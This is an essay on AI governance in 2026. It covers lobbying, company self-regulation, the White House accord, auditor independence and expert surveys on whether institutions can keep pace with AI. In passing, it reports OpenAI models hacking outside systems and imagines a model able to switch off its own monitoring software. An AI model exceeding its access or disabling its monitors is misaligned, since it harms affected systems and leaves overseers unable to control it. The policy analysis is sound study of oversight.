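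AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was putting $65 million into state elections. Anthropic announced the same month that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These figures date from well before the November midterms, so they are not final totals.

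This is lobbying and campaign spending, not capture, and there is money on both sides, though Leading the Future's $125 million is more than six times Anthropic's gift. The spending may influence even legislators who receive none of it, if they see a colleague face a multimillion-dollar campaign after sponsoring an AI law.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

A company that governs its own safety has advantages no regulator can match, because its staff can see an unreleased model, stop a training run the same afternoon and fix a problem without waiting for a hearing. The main weakness of self-governance is that the people who have to follow the rules can often change them.

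The most famous test came in November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board had the legal power to do this, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. The dispute was about more than safety, but it showed that a board's formal authority may have little effect if staff and investors side with the chief executive.

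Employees can also restrain a company. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that over 3,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, an AI project for the US Department of Defense. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that promise from its AI principles.

Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. It dropped its unilateral commitment, part of its safety policy since 2023, to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. The company argued that if one careful developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. It also said that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone, that tests had left it unclear whether models had crossed certain thresholds, and that governments had shown little interest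 in regulation. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on risk.

This reasoning is coherent, because in a prisoner's dilemma a developer that stops alone loses the race and may not make anyone safer. But the rivalry between AI companies was already well known in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic gave its commitment up as that time approached. Outsiders who had treated the promise as a safeguard learned that it would last only as long as the company agreed with it.

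On November 18, 2026, a statement organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

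The best answer to the statement is the one Anthropic gave in February, along with its offer to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same. A reader can accept that answer and still agree with the statement, because a company with good reasons for racing may still be dangerous. "Not safe" is also a different claim from "less safe than its rivals," and the signers probably disagreed about the second. The critics have ties to AI companies too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. That doesn't make the criticism wrong, but it shows how hard it is to find a knowledgeable judge with no connection to any of the companies.

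Commercial pressure on these internal rules is growing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions." If he meant that public shareholders would make such decisions harder, the same concern applies to Anthropic.

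### The dismissals at OpenAI

Basu also describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff noticed and understood the problem, but the executives made the wrong decision about it. An outside evaluator could help in such a case, but only if employees can speak to it freely.

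On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust," which gave its employees reason to wonder whether overseers are independent of the company. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

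Both accounts could be partly true. A company that invites evaluators in still has good reasons to control which files are shared outside it, since some could help an attacker or a competitor. But an employee whose job is to inform those evaluators will sometimes have to judge what the evaluators need. Whether the three went too far depends on what they shared, how they shared it and what OpenAI had authorized. The public accounts don't settle any of this, and OpenAI itself decided the dispute, though it was a party to it.

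California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but its list of recipients doesn't include private evaluators such as METR. A legislature that wants companies to rely on outside evaluators could add them to the list and set rules about which secrets an employee may share.

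On November 16, 38 days after the dismissals, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to sign. He also argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's September 12 promise to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention the earlier promise.

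### Grading the companies from outside

Some organizations assess the companies without seeking inside access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives them letter grades. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and organized the evidence into 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and accountability. A panel of outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, were in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe.

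The institute isn't neutral about the industry. It organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Its president, Max Tegmark, signed the November statement against Anthropic. The institute's views probably affect what the index measures more than how the panel grades companies. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, for example, wouldn't mark a company down for having no plan to control it.

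The index is more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether any of them is safe enough. Its evidence comes mostly from what companies publish and the questions they choose to answer, so a company that does careful safety work but keeps it secret could get a poor grade. An index also can't compel a company to reveal a dangerous internal model. It influences companies mainly by embarrassing them, which works best on those that care about their reputation for safety.

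### The White House accord

The US government's main response to the year's incidents was to ask the companies to arrange their own oversight. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

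1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

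The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start."

It had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published a set that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. They appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

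| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying |

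The deadlines cover hiring auditors but not finishing audits, so a company could sign a contract on December 31 and still have no findings a year later. Each company will also hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, and will write those standards itself. An auditor can check whether a company meets its own standard, but a favorable report means little if the standard is low. Two companies could both pass even if only one tests its models before using them internally.

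The US tried a similar arrangement in 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden. Some called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The new accord adds dates and a role for the board but still doesn't specify either.

### Who chooses and pays the auditors

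Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm to audit controls that the firm helped design, or exclude the worst risks from the audit. Desai's own company sells AI audits and would benefit from rules requiring accredited auditors, but the accord does leave these questions open.

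An auditor has a financial incentive to report honestly when the expected cost of being caught softening a report is greater than the expected loss of business from an unfavorable one. Suppose a client's future business is worth $10 million, and an honest but unfavorable report raises the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points. The expected loss is then $4 million. If exposure of a softened report would cost the auditor $20 million, the chance of exposure has to be above 20% for honesty to be the better financial choice. The chance may be lower than that in AI audits, because few outsiders can see the evidence.

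An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that how auditors are hired, paid and checked affects what they report. Factories there hired and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system on a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories reduced their pollution.

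Repeating an auditor's work would be harder for AI, because judging whether a model is safe is much harder than measuring smoke. But random assignment and a central fund don't depend on the technology, since they reduce *a* by taking the choice of auditor away from the company.

Anthropic has accepted part of this argument. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and said when it announced this that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to easily survive losing the fee. But it has a business partnership with Anthropic and helps its own clients use Claude, so a damning report could hurt both companies' sales.

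Refusing payment from AI companies doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either. METR has long said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it can't study an unreleased model unless the company gives it access. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the need for future access can therefore influence what evaluators write. The paper criticizes the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. It found that the Forum's check on employment misses recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

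These gaps are serious because they could compromise an evaluation, though they aren't evidence that any evaluation has been compromised. Closing all of them would exclude many of the people who can do the work, since the best preparation for evaluating a frontier model is to have worked on one. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after evaluating it would lose less expertise than barring former employees from doing evaluations.

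*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose members have long worried about catastrophic AI. These critics may fear that evaluators will exaggerate the danger, whereas Bak-Coleman fears that they will be too friendly to the companies. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds and publishing their methods would partly address both concerns.

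### After a bad report

Suppose an auditor finds that an unreleased model can switch off the software that monitors it. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. The company might dispute the finding, as Desai imagines, or decide that a partial fix is good enough. None of the four layers gives the auditor the power to stop the company from using the model. The committee is the last stage, and its members are directors of the company.

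Publication would put more pressure on the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments and that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees are working in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Some redaction is necessary, since a report explaining how to disable a monitor would help attackers, but the company shouldn't make the final decision about what to remove. A government body with security clearance, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could read the full version and judge whether a deletion protects the public or only the company.

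Financial auditing offers a partial model. The auditor of the energy company Enron had also earned millions from it as a consultant. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed a law in 2002 that made a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring auditors. The law also banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client and created a public body to inspect their work. The accord's board committee resembles the first reform, but the accord has no equivalent of the other two. Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors under that law, so the arrangement can work if someone checks the auditors.

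### The case for voluntary arrangements

The strongest argument for voluntary oversight is that it can start quickly. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators on September 12 and was giving METR access within 33 days. OpenAI took 65 days to sign with its four assessors. The accord's companies have 93 days to hire auditors. The EU took 39 months to write its AI Act, and companies' duties began later still. If the next two years are as dangerous as Amodei thinks, an imperfect audit this winter may be more useful than an excellent one in 2030.

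Companies also know things that no legislature could put into a law today. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A law written now might lock in tests that models have learned to recognize, whereas a company and an evaluator can change a test the following week. Evaluators who have worked inside the companies can later tell legislators which records matter and how much access an audit needs.

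Speed and flexibility are good reasons to start with voluntary oversight, but not to keep it voluntary. A company can leave a voluntary accord, and is most likely to do so when an auditor finds a problem that is expensive to fix. Companies that don't sign have no duties under it. The accord could also delay a law if legislators conclude that the problem is solved. David Sacks has already treated the accord as a success, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

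Voluntary promises can acquire some legal force in the meantime. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, which could include advertising an audit as independent when it wasn't. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks, so a company that wrote the accord's commitments into its framework would risk a fine if it lied about keeping them. The company's contract with its auditor could also require the full report to go to a government agency on the same day as the board receives it. That would need no new law and would make a bad result harder to hide.

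## Whether AI researchers judge institutions well

Training in machine learning does not teach anyone how legislatures, regulators or courts work. A critic could therefore dismiss the researchers' doubts about institutions as follows:

1. AI researchers are experts on AI.
2. Their doubt concerns institutions.
3. Expertise in one field does not carry over to another.
4. Their doubt therefore deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

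The third premise is mostly right. A chemist may know exactly how a drug works and not know why the drug agency takes a year to approve it. But the argument applies only when people accept researchers' judgments on trust. When a researcher gives a reason, anyone can check it. For example, a reader can see that a compute threshold becomes less effective as software improves, without relying on an engineer's political judgment.

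The second premise is only partly true, because several of the researchers' reasons are technical:

| Reason for doubt | What AI researchers are well placed to judge | What takes other knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions are slow | How fast AI is improving | How fast an agency can act when it wants to |
| Rules are hard to write and check | Whether a test or threshold tracks the danger | How courts and inspectors cope with imprecise rules |
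| Governments lack expertise and information | Whether an official's technical analysis is sound | Whether a government could recruit better people |
| Competition punishes restraint | Whether outsiders could detect a secret training run | Whether Washington and Beijing would keep an agreement |
| Overseers depend on companies | What an evaluator would need to see | Whether officials are serving the industry |

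Researchers can also go wrong when they draw legal conclusions from technical facts. Many imprecise legal rules work tolerably well, though a programmer may see them as broken. Drivers and surgeons must take "reasonable care," for example, and courts decide afterward what that meant. Drug regulators can't measure a new drug's safety directly, so they make the company produce the evidence. Similarly, regulators may not need a single number that captures the danger of self-improving AI, even if researchers are right that none exists.

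### What foreign policy experts expect

Ignorance of government probably doesn't fully explain AI researchers' doubt about institutions, because many people who know government better share it. However, the surveys of these people show less than their headlines suggest.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, surveyed its members and people at partner institutes abroad between April 30 and June 16, 2026. In its July summary, CFR reported that only 5% of about 350 experts expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and that over 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented. Over 70% considered a serious accident the most likely trigger for change, and regulatory capture was among the experts' top concerns.

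The 5% comes from a question in CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, about how well institutions "in different countries" will have kept pace by 2035. It is a forecast that groups together every country's regulators and courts. Respondents could also choose "neither lagging nor keeping pace," so the other 95% didn't all predict failure.

The fragmentation question covered international governance, on a scale from all major countries following common, enforced rules to each running its own competing framework. If every major country regulated AI competently but differently, governance would count as fragmented, much as it is for food safety and taxation today. Researchers who expect fragmentation therefore have serious doubts about treaties, but not necessarily about regulators.

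The claim about accidents goes beyond what CFR's survey asked. Respondents were asked how much each of seven events would shift their estimates if it happened within three years, but not which event was most likely. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 70% thought a serious accident or a binding treaty would make governance more coherent.

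Capture was one of four specific answers offered when foreign policy experts were asked where the gap between AI and institutions was most likely to cause instability. CFR named three of the four, including capture, as top concerns, so it was not hard for an answer to be named. The result still shows that many of these experts take capture seriously, but they might not have raised it unprompted.

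The sample is also an imperfect check on AI researchers' judgment, because it includes some AI researchers. Among the 232 people who described their work, 17% were in AI or computer science research and 13% worked in government or a multilateral organization. The largest group, 28%, specialized in international relations or security. These specialists may know a lot about treaties but little about how a domestic agency inspects a company.

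### What former officials report

A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, polled people closer to those who would have to do the work. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) invited 350 national security specialists, and 111 completed the survey between April 30 and July 15. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly a quarter of that group had served for at least 20.

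Respondents named speed of response (59%), legal and regulatory frameworks (48%), and coordination between government and companies (38%) among the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats. In written answers about what the national security community fails to understand, many respondents described a shortage of technical staff that leaves officials dependent on companies. One wrote that there was "no independent capacity for evaluation," and another complained that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still."

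These answers support the argument from expertise better than the argument from speed. When an official reports having to accept a supplier's claims because nobody in the office could test them, the official is describing something an AI researcher would rarely see. But many of the complaints about slowness were that the armed forces are slow to buy and use AI, and some respondents blamed excessive caution. Those respondents might say that the Pentagon is far too slow and also oppose new rules for AI companies.

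Their experience was also concentrated in particular departments. Of those who had served in government, 47% had worked at the Department of Defense. Only 9%, or about nine people, had worked at the Department of Commerce, which enforces export controls and houses the government's AI testing center.

One question did cover readiness for a particular task, managing AI in nuclear systems, and almost none of the respondents thought the US government was prepared. Only 42 people answered that optional section on nuclear weapons, but most were specialists in defense or in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so they were judging an institution they knew.

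The survey's most quoted result concerns catastrophic risk. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and said how much risk of this kind society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. However, only 56 people gave a usable answer to both questions:

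| Estimated risk compared with the respondent's own limit | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| Lower | 39% | 22 |

The 61% is therefore 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. The survey's foreword calls them "a majority of respondents," which is wrong. A fairer summary is that those willing to name a limit were divided, and many others wouldn't name one. About a third of those who answered that question would accept only a risk below 1%, while 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more.

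The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. The web summary, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, also misreports this result, saying that 33% of respondents expected it to happen.

The Future of Life Institute, the campaigning nonprofit behind the AI Safety Index, supported the survey and was a partner in it. The think tank says that its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and there is no sign that anyone altered the answers. Sponsorship is more likely to affect the choice of questions and who spends 30 to 50 minutes answering them. The written answers about dependence on companies are less open to this objection because respondents raised the subject themselves. But they were asked for the community's most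 significant gap, which made it hard to answer that there wasn't one.

### Technology experts and local officials

*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports what a broader group told Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center about life with AI. The center invited more than 4,000 technology experts, academics and policy people, and 386 responded between December 2025 and February 2026. They were not a random sample. In many of the essays, respondents called for institutions to lead, with proposals such as independent safety audits and enforceable red lines.

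Experts who want institutions to lead don't necessarily doubt that they can. Someone who calls on governments to audit AI companies, for example, must think that governments could learn to do it. The center's multiple-choice questions were about people rather than institutions. In their answers, 45% of respondents expected most people to be only a little or not at all resilient to AI's growing role, while 53% expected them to be somewhat or very resilient. The canvassing is therefore better evidence that experts want more from institutions than that they have given up on them.

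*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Asked whether they would feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, 52% said no and 30% said yes.

This is unusually direct evidence, because officials have little to gain from admitting that they are unprepared. But most of them (57%) didn't expect their local governments to make AI policy in the next few years, so many had no reason to prepare. Township supervisors' limited knowledge of AI in 2023 is also almost no evidence of how prepared a federal testing center is in 2026.

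Between the two surveys, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Officials who felt poorly informed still wanted the government to do more, which is another reason not to treat doubt about institutions as opposition to regulation.

### Independent evidence or shared opinion

Agreement between AI researchers and policy experts is much stronger evidence if the two groups reached their views independently. If a former diplomat doubts regulators because she read an AI researcher's warning, counting both opinions means counting the same evidence twice.

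Statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose *n* people estimate something, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*. Their average is then as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the errors of 350 people have a correlation of only 0.1, their answers count as about 10 independent ones. Adding 111 more people who share the same errors leaves the total at about 10. If the 111 instead shared a different set of errors, unrelated to those of the 350, they would add about 9 and nearly double the evidence. The 0.1 is invented, but in general a second survey of people who read the same articles adds very little, however many of them answer.

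There are good reasons to suspect that these groups share sources:

- The two think tanks began collecting responses on the same day, April 30, 2026, and recruited largely through their own networks. Some people may have answered both surveys.
- More than 93% of the national security respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they probably knew the researchers' arguments.
- Severin Field, who interviewed the 25 AI researchers, also contributed an essay to Elon University's canvassing.
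- About a quarter of the Elon essayists who answered a question about it had used a language model to help write their responses, which might make essays more alike.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports a similar finding about predictions of AI. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of forecasters, the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals did not differ systematically. The groups may have looked at the same good evidence, or they may have been listening to each other.

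Some of the agreement does look independent. The former officials complained about military data locked in separate systems and about purchasing rules that punish any failure. These are details of their own work, which they are unlikely to have taken from AI researchers' essays. The local officials were describing their own knowledge, which they could not have learned about from anyone else.

The foreign policy experts also disagreed sharply about how widely frontier AI would spread. Brandt and Segal found that 46% expected it to stay in a few hands and 54% expected it to reach dozens of countries and other actors, with few answers in between. A large majority still expected fragmented governance, so their pessimism about international rules doesn't seem to depend on a single picture of AI taken from a common source. It may come from years of watching countries fail to agree on other issues.

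The surveys weaken the objection that AI researchers lack the expertise to judge institutions. People with long careers in government have also reported that institutions respond slowly, have too few technical staff and depend on companies. But the several hundred survey responses aren't all independent observations.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

Low response rates leave a lot of room for bias. The organization AI Impacts approached about 20,000 researchers for the 2023 *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and about 14% responded. Half of those gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The true share among everyone approached could range from 7%, if none of the nonrespondents agreed, to 93%, if all of them did. It is surely much closer to the middle, but the responses alone can't show how close.

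Worried researchers may be more willing to respond to surveys, and seniority may also affect who responds. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said that such surveys may attract more junior people. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have said more about companies and discrimination than about extinction.

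Other critics objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not all researchers believe. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

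Critics also pointed to money from funders linked to effective altruism. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that her colleagues held a wide range of views and that she had written a detailed case against expecting extinction. She thought it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered extinction a real concern, and she thought at least one survey should include the question. Her team had also tried to improve the sample by contacting more people and covering more conferences.

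Grace is right that the question is worth asking. Asking people to suppose that something will happen is a normal way to learn what they think would follow, but a headline that leaves out the supposition is misleading. Dietterich's complaint is more useful for judging institutions. He said the survey focused on how much to worry instead of on analyzing risks carefully and setting policy to reduce them.

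Imprecise wording can make even a careful survey's results misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first account of the expert panel because it had presented answers to one question as the probability of each of three kinds of AI progress. Panelists had instead predicted what share of the panel would later choose each description of progress. Someone who expects fast progress but thinks colleagues will be slow to admit it would answer those two questions differently.

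### Company interests and academic caution

Employees of AI companies have a stake in how people see governments as well as AI. Talk of incompetent regulators may help a company argue that it should supervise itself. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, accepts that some skepticism is healthy when companies are about to sell shares at enormous valuations. But he questions whether any company would choose to advertise how much damage its product could do, and he has the impression that many of the employees who raise concerns are entirely sincere.

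People can sincerely believe what suits them, so sincerity doesn't rule out bias. It helps to consider what someone risks by making a statement. An employee who says that her own company can't be trusted to govern itself may lose friends, promotion or her job, so her statement deserves more weight than a claim that Washington doesn't understand AI, which she could make at very little risk. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* fall between these two cases. They asked for government help in making a slowdown possible, and they would be unlikely to do that if they simply wanted governments to stay away.

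Academics may err in the other direction. Conitzer, an academic AI researcher, traces their caution to the "AI winters," periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. Academics responded by emphasizing rigorous results over predictions. A professor's silence about regulators therefore isn't evidence that she trusts them, since she may keep her doubts private because the subject is speculative and outside her field.

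Conitzer also describes an October 2026 event that shows how little agreement there is on what institutions should be ready for. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, assigned participants to working groups, and his group had to list the conditions under which proceeding with recursive self-improvement would make sense. One member dropped out because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others produced a long one, ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes.

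Conitzer concluded that some participants were imagining a better version of today's AI, and others an AI whose thinking people couldn't follow at all. A government could plausibly prepare for the first by repairing vulnerable software, but nobody knows what preparing for the second would involve. So two researchers who agree that institutions "aren't ready" may be describing failures at different tasks, and a policy expert who agrees with both may have a third in mind.

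### The forecasting record

Experts' past predictions are a more objective test, at least of their views on AI. The clearest case is a forecast of AI scores on a set of hard programming problems, from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of late 2025. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

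The forecast was far too low, but the test was small. A commenter pointed out that the set contained 15 problems, so the score of 33% meant solving five and the forecast of 14% meant solving about two. The panel's median also isn't strictly an AI researcher's forecast. Still, the miss fits a pattern, because an earlier study by the institute found that both subject experts and people with excellent forecasting records underestimated AI's progress on three other benchmarks.

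Another group did better. Epoch AI analyzed predictions that 421 people had made about AI in 2025. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Some of their median forecasts were:

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on very hard math problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
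| Score on software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on hacking challenges (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were roughly right about most of the tests, so not everyone who knows AI underestimates it. They were much less accurate about society. They expected about half the revenue that the companies earned and about three times as much public concern as there was.

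In explaining their forecasts, many forecasters wrote that they expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on hacking tests, because the scores would bring scrutiny. Epoch AI suggests that this was one reason they underestimated the Cybench result. If so, people with technical knowledge were too cynical in predicting an institution's behavior. This is weak evidence, because only a few dozen people explained their forecasts, but it bears more directly on how well AI researchers judge institutions than any benchmark score does.

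Underestimating AI strengthens the argument from speed if institutions are as slow as people assume. But the gap depends on the speed of both AI and institutions, and a benchmark measures only AI. Someone might have expected AI to improve slowly and the government to take years to restrain a frontier company. That person would have been wrong about AI in December 2025 and wrong about the government the following June, when the Commerce Department did so in three days. The first mistake would lead them to underestimate the gap, and the second to overestimate it. The programming result doesn't show which mistake is larger, or whether the person judges governments well.

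AI researchers rarely make predictions about governments, and the ones they make are usually too vague to score. Some of Field's interviewees thought a government might step in against a leading company that kept its models to itself. They were half right, in that the US government acted against Anthropic in 2026, but it did so because the company had released its models.

Better evidence would be easy to collect. Someone could ask AI researchers and former officials to give probabilities for the same dated questions, such as whether all six companies in the White House accord will have hired an external auditor by December 31, 2026, or whether the Australian government will introduce its AI bill before the end of 2027. Their answers to a few dozen such questions would start to show which group understands institutions better, and whether researchers tend to expect too little of institutions.
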